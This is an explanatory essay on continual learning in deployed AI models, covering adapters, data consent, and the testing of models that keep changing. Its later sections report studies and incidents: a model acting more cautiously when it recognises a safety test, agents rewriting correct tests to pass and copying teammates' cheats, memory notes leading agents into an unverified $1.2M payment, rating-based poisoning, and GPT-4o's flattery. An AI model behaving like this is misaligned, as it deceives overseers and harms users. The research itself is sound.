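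In practice, $x$ would be something in the copy's context, and some cues work much better than others. If the model learns to link each firm's name to its layout, the developer has to train it on every firm, and it can't tell which layout a new firm uses. If it learns to follow the layout in last year's ledger, it can get the entry right at a firm it has never seen. The firms can pool the habit of checking which preference applies, while each firm's preference stays in its own records. This doesn't help when the records don't show the preference, and Lin thinks much real work is like that, with no clear signal of what makes a result good.

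### One model, many adapters, or both

A developer could put every lesson into one set of shared weights. It could instead freeze the main model and train an adapter for each customer, or it could keep improving the shared model and put an adapter on top.

The cost of an adapter is easy to estimate. In LoRA, the common type, training leaves a large matrix of weights $W$ alone and learns two thin matrices, $A$ and $B$, whose product is added to it:

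$$Wx \;\rightarrow\; Wx + BAx$$

If $W$ turns a list of $d_{in}$ numbers into a list of $d_{out}$ numbers, and the thin matrices have a width (or rank) of $r$, the adapter needs $r(d_{in} + d_{out})$ weights for that matrix. Qwen3.6-27B, an open model from 2026, has 64 layers, each with three large matrices that convert between lists of 5,120 and 17,408 numbers. At rank 16, an adapter for all of these has

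$$64 \times 3 \times 16 \times (5{,}120 + 17{,}408) \approx 69 \text{ million weights}$$

At two bytes per parameter, each customer's adapter takes up 138 megabytes, compared with 54 gigabytes for the model. Adapters for 10,000 customers would take up 1.4 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary disk, while 10,000 complete copies of the model would take up 540 terabytes. Using a higher rank or adapting the model's other matrices would make each adapter larger, but a rank of 64 still requires only about 550 megabytes per customer.

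Adapters also avoid most of the serving penalty that Patel described for private weights. Suppose a chip handles 64 requests at once, each from a different customer. For each new token, it reads the shared weights once and then 64 adapters, which add about 16% to the data read. With 64 private models, it would have to read 64 full sets of weights, or 3,456 gigabytes.

| Design | What customers pool | What stays local | Storage for 10,000 customers | Weights read per token step, 64 customers |
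|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared set of weights | Every lesson used in training | Notes and records | 54 GB | 54 GB |
| Fixed model, adapter per customer | Nothing | Every lesson | 1.4 TB | 63 GB |
| Shared model that keeps learning, with adapters | Lessons used to train the shared part | Lessons in the adapter | 1.4 TB | 63 GB |

Training costs more than storage. Dennis and colleagues spent about \$5 per user per night on a model with 7 billion weights. At that rate, training for 10,000 customers would cost \$50,000 a night, or about \$1,800 each per year. A larger model would cost more, but probably still much less than a bookkeeper's wages.

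The third design seems best in principle, because training can divide the lessons by itself. If the shared weights and the adapters are trained together, each firm's corrections change its own adapter, and everyone's corrections change the shared weights. If 90 firms want a separate account and ten don't, the shared weights learn the majority's layout, and ten adapters learn to reverse it. But an adapter is a set of adjustments to particular weights, and it may stop working when those weights change. A developer that released a new shared model every five hours, as Cursor did, would have to check 10,000 adapters each time and retrain the ones that had broken. The shared weights also learn from every firm's data, so this design doesn't protect a confidential fact unless the developer keeps it out of the data used to train them.

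Cursor used the first design, and Dennis and colleagues used the second. Neither experiment put the same lessons into both a shared model and separate adapters, so we can't tell from them how much a customer gains from other customers' lessons or loses when those lessons conflict with its own. Training with LoRA can also cause heavy forgetting, as it did in the trivia experiment by Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues. The developer can restore the old model by removing the adapter, but the forgetting affects the customer for as long as the adapter is in use.

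Engram is trying the per-team design commercially with Notion, Microsoft and the legal AI company Harvey. Its founders told Sequoia Capital that they use several kinds of adapter and need direct access to a model's weights, so open models are the easiest to work with. Biderman said that a model trained on a team's documents can use a hundredth as many tokens, because it doesn't have to search and reread the files. His example was questions about people and priorities, whose answers are scattered across many documents. These are the company's claims about its own product. The design is also a kind of pooling, since everyone on the team, and every copy that works for it, would use the same adapter.

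### Whether learning on the job favors specialists

Lin expects a world in which everyone has a different model. Baseten's *Continual learning and the post monolith AI era* (2026) goes further and argues that one general model can't keep learning at a reasonable price. Its thesis is that "the cost of continual learning scales with generality". The argument goes roughly like this:

1. A network's memories depend on its internal code, and further learning changes that code. (Baseten takes this from Millidge.)
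2. The known remedies either restrict each update to a few weights or freeze part of the network.
3. Restricting the update works only if knowledge is separable, but a network generalizes because it reuses the same features for many purposes. Freezing a part means that it can never improve.
4. The more a model knows, the more an update can break, and the more the developer has to keep consistent.
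5. A model that handles only insurance claims has little else to break, so it can update freely.

Baseten predicts thousands and eventually millions of specialist models, with a routing system that picks one for each request. The models would call each other through APIs but would not share weights. This would leave almost nothing of Patel's idea of a single model that learns every job. Baseten would profit from this because it sells the infrastructure for running many models, but its argument still deserves an answer.

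The third step is sound. The fourth is plausible, but Baseten also says, without offering a measurement, that the overhead grows faster than linearly with a model's scope. The evidence on forgetting partly weighs against this, since Lampinen's review found that size and broad pretraining reduce interference. A larger model has more room to keep insurance and tax apart. Many large models also send each token through only a few of their internal subnetworks, so an update from one kind of work need not change all the weights equally.

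Baseten's comparison with people is weaker. It argues that the brain avoids the problem by specializing, since a surgeon doesn't also know tax law and Mandarin. But the main reason a surgeon doesn't know tax law is that she never had the years to study it, and surgeons who do learn Mandarin don't forget how to operate. Time doesn't limit a developer running thousands of copies in the same way.

Ren and colleagues found that medical training slowed a model's learning of other subjects, but not of medicine. This supports arguments both for and against specialist models. A specialist could keep learning in its own field for a long time, but it would become harder to retrain when the field changed. Specialists also can't easily pass lessons to each other. If a bookkeeping model learned to check contracts for unusual payment terms, a legal model would have to learn this separately, while one shared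 model might have used the lesson for both kinds of work.

Biderman expects general models to lag behind particular customers by about three to six months on new and unusual tasks, and then to catch up. If he is right, the two approaches could coexist, because an adapter would repeatedly lose its advantage in general skills but keep its advantage in knowledge of one firm.

Baseten makes a more useful distinction between tasks and jobs. It considers continual learning essentially solved for a fixed task, such as summarizing documents, because a company can collect thousands of examples, retrain and test. An employee's job is harder to automate this way because nobody can list all the tasks in advance and an employee may hear an instruction once and have to follow it forever. The contractor's 5% is such an instruction, and specializing doesn't help, since a model that knows only bookkeeping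 still has just one message from which to learn the rule.

### Whose lessons a developer may use

Even a perfect shared model could learn only from data that its developer is allowed to use. The largest developers already pool lessons from individual customers to some extent. OpenAI, for example, may train on the chats of individuals who haven't opted out. If someone who has opted out rates an answer with a thumbs up or down, OpenAI may train on the whole conversation, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. The terms for individual users therefore allow something close to Patel's idea of a thumbs up that sends a copy's lessons to the base model.

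Anthropic moved in the same direction in 2025. It had previously trained on users' chats only if they opted in, as Wheeler (2025) noted in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*. Under Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), people on the Free, Pro and Max plans choose whether to allow training on their chats, and Anthropic keeps the data for five years if they do and 30 days if they don't. Users still had this choice in July 2026, according to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*.

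Both companies exclude businesses by default, including firms that build products on the models through an API (a programming interface). OpenAI lets organizations opt in, project by project, to sharing feedback, test results, fine-tuning data or ordinary traffic, but many firms have reasons to refuse. In July 2026, after Anthropic announced that it would start developing drugs while selling its models to drug companies, Alex Karp, who runs the software company Palantir, asked whether firms were giving AI developers their data as well as paying them for tokens. BetaKit reported that the investor David Sacks agreed with him. Karp sells competing software, but drug companies have their own reason to worry that data they share could help Anthropic compete with them.

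As a result, a shared model learns about work mainly from individuals, many of them freelancers, students or hobbyists, and much less from the large firms where copies would encounter the most unusual cases.

The accounting firm also can't consent for the contractor's customers, who are named in its files but have no agreement with the AI developer, and its contract with the contractor may forbid sharing. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires a legal basis for using personal data and gives people a right, with exceptions, to have it erased. A developer can erase a chat log or delete a firm's adapter within seconds, but removing one person's details from shared weights is much harder. The only sure method is to go back to a checkpoint from before the model learned them. Anthropic's terms reflect this difficulty, since they exclude a deleted conversation only from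 "future" training.

Filtering the training data helps, but not enough. OpenAI says it reduces the personal information in its training data, and Anthropic filters or obscures sensitive data. But a business secret may contain no personal information, and a builder with the only hospital contract in a small town is easy to identify without a name. The training methods add to the danger. Dennis and colleagues trained their model on many wordings of each idea so that it could answer any question about it. If a model learned whom the builder bills in this way, and its weights were shared, a rival could ask it for that information.

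### The disputed enzyme

A dispute in the autumn of 2026 showed how hard it is to settle where a model's knowledge came from. On September 23, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) reported an enzyme system in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria. About 950 Claude agents had searched a database for 21 hours. They gathered more than 200,000 enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, picked out 3,500 candidate systems and wrote reports on 20. In one of the 20, the gene for the enzyme sits beside a partner gene and a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats. The layout resembles part of CRISPR, the basis of a gene-editing tool, but nobody yet knows what the system does.

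Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had been studying the same enzymes for four years and had known about the repeats for more than a year. The team hadn't published the finding but had shared unpublished work with Claude while using it to write code and draft manuscripts. Mestre told The New York Times he was concerned that "this information was used to train future versions of the models", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026). Anthropic replied that Claude "was also not trained on any user transcripts" and that its biology team has no access to them.

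In October Mestre told CNN that the two discoveries were "essentially the same finding". Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) reports that he did not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work and said he couldn't prove it had. He thought it more likely that the search had relied on more existing knowledge and human direction than Anthropic suggested.

Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues write in Anthropic's technical report, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, that the session transcripts show Claude reading the DNA directly and recognizing the odd repeats. They also traced this recognition to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. This evidence makes an independent discovery plausible, especially since another biologist told the Times that many people in the field knew of such systems. But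 it can't rule out a leak, because a model trained on the Copenhagen drafts might also look at the DNA and notice the repeats. The best evidence against a leak is therefore Anthropic's statement about its training data, which outsiders can't check. They also can't compare the two discoveries while Mestre's work remains unpublished.

If the model had learned from Mestre's chats, this would have been the kind of pooling Patel describes, in which one expert's lesson reaches hundreds of copies at once. Mestre would have lost credit for years of work. He said he would stop using Claude on the suspicion alone, according to Newsroom America's *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026). Such suspicion makes it harder for a developer to learn from experts, because it needs them to keep talking to its model.

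### How much of the pooling claim survives

The claim is strongest for general skills. These skills seldom conflict, many users teach the same ones, and a shared model can learn them from customers who consent to share their data. The model would be slowest to learn skills found only in a few firms that are reluctant to share theirs.

Pooling local facts across firms has almost no benefit. These facts also change often, which Biderman considers a reason for caution about putting them in weights. Within a firm, however, the customer wants them pooled. Patel expects a new AI worker to read a company's messages and files in minutes and acquire the skills of its other AI workers. For a company that runs 1,000 copies, an adapter or a good set of shared notes could provide much of this without sending anything to competitors.

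When customers' preferences conflict, the shared model can learn which questions to ask and where to look for the answers, and each customer supplies its own answers. Averaging the preferences would serve only the majority.

Confidential lessons mostly have to stay where they were learned, unless their owners agree to sell them. This matters because a model trained on public text most lacks what experts haven't published. People handle the same problem imperfectly. An accountant who changes firms takes her skills with her and is supposed to leave the client list behind, and contracts and professional ethics mostly hold her to that. Biderman calls a digital version of this "a holy grail", in which a worker's AI could carry skills to the next job with the old employer's secrets removed. He didn't say how to remove them, and his cofounder's point about facts and skills suggests that it will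 be difficult.

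## Whether a model that keeps changing can be tested and trusted

If a developer trains a wrong lesson into shared weights, every copy makes the same mistake, so pooling what copies learn spreads errors as widely as improvements. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, partly by training it on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the new version flattered people, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it, but a developer whose model learned from use all day would have much less time to test each change.

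### Tests that expire

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) argues that safety testing depends on an easily overlooked step, freezing the model's weights. A developer trains a model, freezes it, tests it and releases it, so users get the same model that was tested. If the weights change during use, the test results describe only an earlier version.

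In the essay's hypothetical example, a programming assistant called CodeBot refuses to write malware when testers ask. Over the next six months, it learns about software exploits from security researchers who have good reasons to discuss them. It also learns that people who object to a refusal usually turn out to be legitimate, so it refuses less often. It may also learn to recognize the formal style of a safety test and behave more cautiously there than elsewhere. This last change would be the worst for testers, because their results would stay good while the model's ordinary behavior got worse. Testing more often might not help, because the model could learn from the tests.

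CodeBot is hypothetical, but *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren et al., 2025) reports something similar in real models that trained on tasks they had made up. Every model tested gave fewer safe responses afterward. Shao and colleagues measured the safety of two of the models, each with 7 billion weights, every ten steps over 200 steps of training, and it declined gradually. After being trained to operate a computer, one model followed harmful instructions it had previously refused and clicked on phishing sites it had previously avoided.

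None of this required an attacker, because training on other tasks can erode a model's ability to refuse harmful requests, just as it can erode any other ability. A developer can protect it in the same ways, for instance by mixing safety examples into each round of training. The models in this study practiced coding, planning or computer use, so the results show what happens when a developer does nothing to preserve safety during training.

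### 144 checkpoints in 30 days

Governments also plan their tests around releases. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of June 2, called for a voluntary framework under which developers could give the US government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before the models went to other trusted partners. The order applies to models above a threshold of hacking ability and explicitly creates no licensing requirement. It does not address updates to a model already in use.

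Cursor's fastest cycle produced a new checkpoint of Composer every five hours. In 30 days, that comes to

$$\frac{30 \times 24}{5} = 144 \text{ checkpoints}$$

At 30 days per checkpoint, one team would need almost 12 years to test a single month's checkpoints. If the team tested only the first, the model would be 144 versions newer by the time the report came out. The order may never apply to a model like Composer, and 30 days is a maximum, but even a week-long test would have the same problem.

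Testing every checkpoint in full would also be wasteful, since most five-hour updates change very little. It makes more sense to decide when to test based on what has changed. A new base model needs a new test. So does a new source of reward, even if the base model stays the same, because the ratings probably helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. New tools or permissions also call for a test, since a flaw that was harmless in a chat can lose money once the model can make payments. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, covers changes to notes, tools and workflow rules as well as weights, so a large change to a shared store of notes might also call for a test.

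Gradual change is harder to detect. Suppose each update raises the rate of some bad behavior by a tenth of a percentage point, from a starting rate of 5%. A test with 1,000 new questions each time can't reliably detect a rise of less than about two points, so every checkpoint looks as good as the one before it. After 144 updates, the rate is 19.4%. The developer therefore has to compare each checkpoint with the last fully tested version as well as with the one before it.

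The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes a limit of this kind, requiring a new evaluation whenever a model has become too different from the version that was tested, but doesn't specify how to measure the difference. One candidate is the divergence that predicted forgetting in *RL's Razor*. Because that measure is an average, it can miss a large change in a few answers. For example, it would be very small for a model that changed only its answer to one question about a bank transfer.

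### Amodei's answer

One way to avoid these problems is to keep the weights of deployed models fixed. In February 2026 the columnist Ross Douthat asked Amodei whether millions of agents could drift away from the values their developers had given them. Amodei replied that today's agents meet a huge variety of situations, but their weights are fixed, so it is as if the same person were in all of them. This has made alignment easier, meaning the work of getting a model to act as its developers intend, and continual learning would bring new alignment problems.

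Amodei doubts that continual learning is necessary, and he suggested that leaving it out might be part of making AI systems safe. He remained skeptical of international agreements but thought one that ruled out a particular path might have a chance. This fits his forecast to Patel that same month, since the solution he expected could be a longer context.

His argument holds for the weights. But the person in his comparison also has a memory, and so do agents that keep notes. Two studies from November 2026 show how much the behavior of a model with fixed weights can depend on what it remembers or sees other agents do.

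### Harmless memories

*The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fisac and colleagues, 2026) gave six models ordinary experiences, let them keep a record, and then tested them on new tasks. In one experiment, a user asked an agent to do a small chore, such as deleting an old to-do file. When the agent asked for confirmation, the user told it not to bother asking, and the agent wrote itself a note. Later, a new copy started with that note in its context and had to do a much riskier task. Its standing instructions still required it to be careful with irreversible actions.

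In one of these tasks, a user asked the agent to apply the settings for a month-end payment run of about $1.2 million. The settings would send the money to an unverified account. Claude Sonnet 4.6 asked about the account in all ten attempts without a note, but sent the money in all ten attempts with a note that the user didn't want to confirm actions.

In another experiment, the agents repaired ten outdated software tests and kept notes on how they did it. They then faced correct tests that had caught a real fault, such as a permission check that gave unknown users administrator rights. Many agents rewrote the test so that it passed, when they should have left it alone and reported the fault. Liang and colleagues also used ImpossibleBench, a benchmark whose tests contradict the instructions, so that an agent can pass only by cheating.

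| Model | Unsafe actions in everyday tasks, without and with a note | Faults hidden by changing a correct test, without and with notes | Rise in cheating on ImpossibleBench with notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.4%, 79% | 11%, 78% | 4 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.6%, 58% | 12%, 77% | 19 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 11%, 39% | 3%, 82% | 16 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.3%, 16% | 5%, 41% | 45 points |
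| Claude Fable 5 | 1.3%, 5% | 0%, 5% | 1 point |

The sixth model, GPT-5.6, hid 36% of the faults without notes and 96% with them. Newer models didn't always do better. Opus 4.8 was fairly resistant in the everyday tasks, but its cheating on ImpossibleBench rose the most, from 29% to 74%. Fable 5, the strongest model in the study, barely changed, which suggests that the problem can be fixed.

Memories of users' feelings also changed models' judgments. After a user described being hurt by uncritical feedback and asked for rigor, Opus 4.7 claimed to find flaws in 60% of sound arguments, up from about 1%. After a user asked for kindness, models became more likely to prefer the user's poem to a better one.

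Much of the trouble started when the agent turned a remark about one chore into a general rule. Judges rated 93% of 599 permission notes as broader than what the user had said. Notes that looked narrow still led to unsafe actions 79% of the time, compared with 86% for the broadest, so checking the wording isn't enough. For Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, a plain transcript of the chore also raised the rate of unsafe actions, to between 10% and 60%. Liang and colleagues designed these tasks to provoke the failure, so the percentages don't indicate how often it happens in real use.

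### Cheating that spreads between agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied what agents pick up from each other in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them copies of one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, and instructions not to write code just to pass a test. An honest agent could fail the test or report it.

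When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that kept a shared record of everyone's work, 94% of the agents who saw that a teammate's cheat had passed also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. When an AI reviewer read the code, it approved only one of 172 cheats. But agents could still see in the record a method that worked, whatever its label, and 34% of those who saw it broke the rule.

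Vaid also planted one cheater in each of several networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbors. Among agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Over four rounds, the share of cheaters grew from 11% to 30%. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share reached only 12%.

Cheating spread more readily than it persisted. When agents moved to a second problem in the same conversation, 70% of those who had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those who hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem. One model, Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a teammate's accepted cheat.

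### From context to weights

Neither Liang and colleagues nor Vaid changed any weights, so their experiments can't show how often training would produce the same failures. They do show that a model's behavior can change while its weights stay fixed. Shao and colleagues also saw this in a programming agent with 480 billion weights, which refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code at first and 54.4% once its context included strategies from its own past work. A developer that follows Amodei's advice therefore still has to test its model with realistic notes and alongside other agents.

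Whether such a failure gets into the weights would depend on how the developer trains the model. In context distillation, if the teacher has read that the user doesn't like confirmations and the practice tasks include payments, the student will learn to pay without asking. Rewarding a model for passing tests can do similar harm, because it also reinforces cheats that pass. Vaid leaves open whether an accepted cheat that enters a training set would do lasting damage.

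Unlike a note, training lets the developer include many tasks where the lesson doesn't apply. The model can then learn, for example, to ask before making a payment even though it needn't ask before deleting a scratch file. But a mistake trained into the weights is harder to undo than a bad note.

### Users who want the model to be wrong

All these failures were accidental, but a model that learns from its users can also learn from people who want to mislead it. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether one user with no access to the training system could change what a model tells everyone just by choosing what to ask and how to rate the answers. They used models with 7 billion weights and made 10% of the 2,000 ratings in the training data malicious. On multiple-choice questions, the share of answers that endorsed a claim about an invented animal rose from 5%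 to between 51% and 65%.

The effect was much weaker when the models answered in their own words. The false claims hardly appeared in those answers until Hillel and colleagues made 5,000 of the 10,000 ratings malicious, and even then only 16% of answers included them. Bad habits were easier to teach than false claims. With the original 200 malicious ratings, the model wrote code with a particular security weakness 60% of the time. The study used small open models, and developers of commercial models may have defenses that it couldn't test.

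In a test with false financial news, 100 malicious ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones raised the rate at which the model chose the false headline from 34% to 73%. Hillel and colleagues think the ordinary ratings didn't counteract the malicious ones because they were about other things. For example, a thousand recipe ratings wouldn't counteract one firm's feedback about retentions, but feedback from a second firm that disagreed would.

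This makes it hard to defend a system meant to learn rare lessons. A developer could ignore any lesson that doesn't come from many independent users, which would stop most lone attackers. But that rule would also discard the bookkeeper's correction about the 5%, which only one firm can supply. Storing such a lesson only in that firm's adapter would limit the damage if it were false, but other firms couldn't benefit from it.

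### What the safeguards catch

GPT-4o's bad update is a good test of the usual safeguards because OpenAI had most of them in place. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update combined several changes, including the new reward based on users' ratings, and that each had looked beneficial separately. The combined version did well on the standard tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the test results and user data and released it on April 24 and 25.

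Regression tests, which put the same questions to each new version, are the quickest safeguard. Cursor ran its test suites within the five-hour cycle. Such tests are good at catching the loss of an ability that someone thought to test. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, so its suite would not have stopped the update. Poisoning can also get past these tests. Hillel and colleagues' poisoned models kept roughly the same scores on a general knowledge benchmark. A developer can add a test after each failure, as OpenAI did, but by then users have encountered the fault.

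Staged release gives a new version to a few users first. This can reveal unexpected problems if the stage is large enough. If a fault appears in one session out of 10,000, the chance of missing it in 30,000 sessions is

$$(1 - 0.0001)^{30{,}000} \approx 5\%$$

A popular product reaches that many sessions quickly, but someone also has to notice the fault, and the people who tried GPT-4o's update liked its flattery. The stage also takes time. If each checkpoint spent two days with a small group before the next one could start, Cursor could release 15 checkpoints in 30 days instead of 144, and its training data would no longer be on-policy.

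A third approach is to check each lesson before the system keeps it. Duan, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *DoppelVet*, point out that a harmful update can look exactly like a harmless one to the system that approves it. In one of their simulated worlds, an agent has to reach its destination without disturbing the sushi on a conveyor belt. Two updates can get the agent there in the same number of steps and with the same score, even though one makes it knock the sushi over. No rule that uses only the score and the number of steps can distinguish the two updates.

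DoppelVet therefore looks for a second update that scores the same but behaves differently. It runs both from the same starting point and has a language model compare the results. If it finds no suitable alternative, or the verdict changes when the order of the two is reversed, it leaves the agent as it was. This raised the chance of ranking a harmful update as riskier than a harmless one from 76% to 94% in the simulated worlds, and from 68% to 83% for notes written by customer service agents. Over ten rounds of updates in the simulated worlds, the share of runs in which the agent got worse at some point fell from 30.39% to 0.43%.

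Duan and colleagues tested this on short programs and written notes. Each check requires running every alternative in every test situation, so 10 alternatives and 20 situations would take 200 runs. That is practical for a note, but each alternative version of the weights would probably require another round of training. The method also needs situations that a developer can replay exactly. A developer can easily restore a ledger to its earlier state, but can't do the same with a client.

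If everything else fails, the developer can go back to an earlier checkpoint. OpenAI noticed the problem by Sunday, April 27, and changed the model's standing instructions that night, which quickly reduced the harm. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. About five days passed between the start of the release and the end of the rollback. In that time, a developer that updated its model every five hours would have produced 24 checkpoints, each built on the faulty one, and rolling back would discard whatever good lessons they contained. If the developer had logged what each round learned from, it could try to repeat the training without the bad data, though most of the data would have come from versions of the model it had just discarded.

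The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative recommends such logs. It also suggests keeping the parts of a model that produce safe behavior separate from the parts that learn, and monitoring the internal features behind a behavior such as refusing harmful requests. A check of 50 such features could run after every update, and might detect damage before the model's answers changed. But according to the essay, the tools for following features through training don't exist yet. Freezing the parts that produce safe behavior may not be enough either, because a model's answer depends on all its parts.

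### Faults that only users find

Developers who update from live use can reasonably reply that no test before release is as thorough as real work. Jackson and colleagues argue, for example, that Composer's users expose flaws in its rewards that a simulation would hide. OpenAI reached a similar view after a few days of use revealed a failure that its review process had let through. It wrote that real-world use helps it find subtle problems, such as changes in tone, that its tests miss.

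Fast updates can also make a fault easier to trace. OpenAI had put several changes into one release and could give only an early assessment of how they had combined to cause the problem. A developer that releases one small change at a time has fewer possible causes to check and can release a fix within hours.

This reply works best for faults that annoy people soon after they occur. If a model retains something it shouldn't, nobody may notice for months. Flattery is even harder to catch, because many users enjoy it and reward it. User feedback helped alert OpenAI to the bad update, but it had also helped train the model to flatter and helped persuade the company to release the update.
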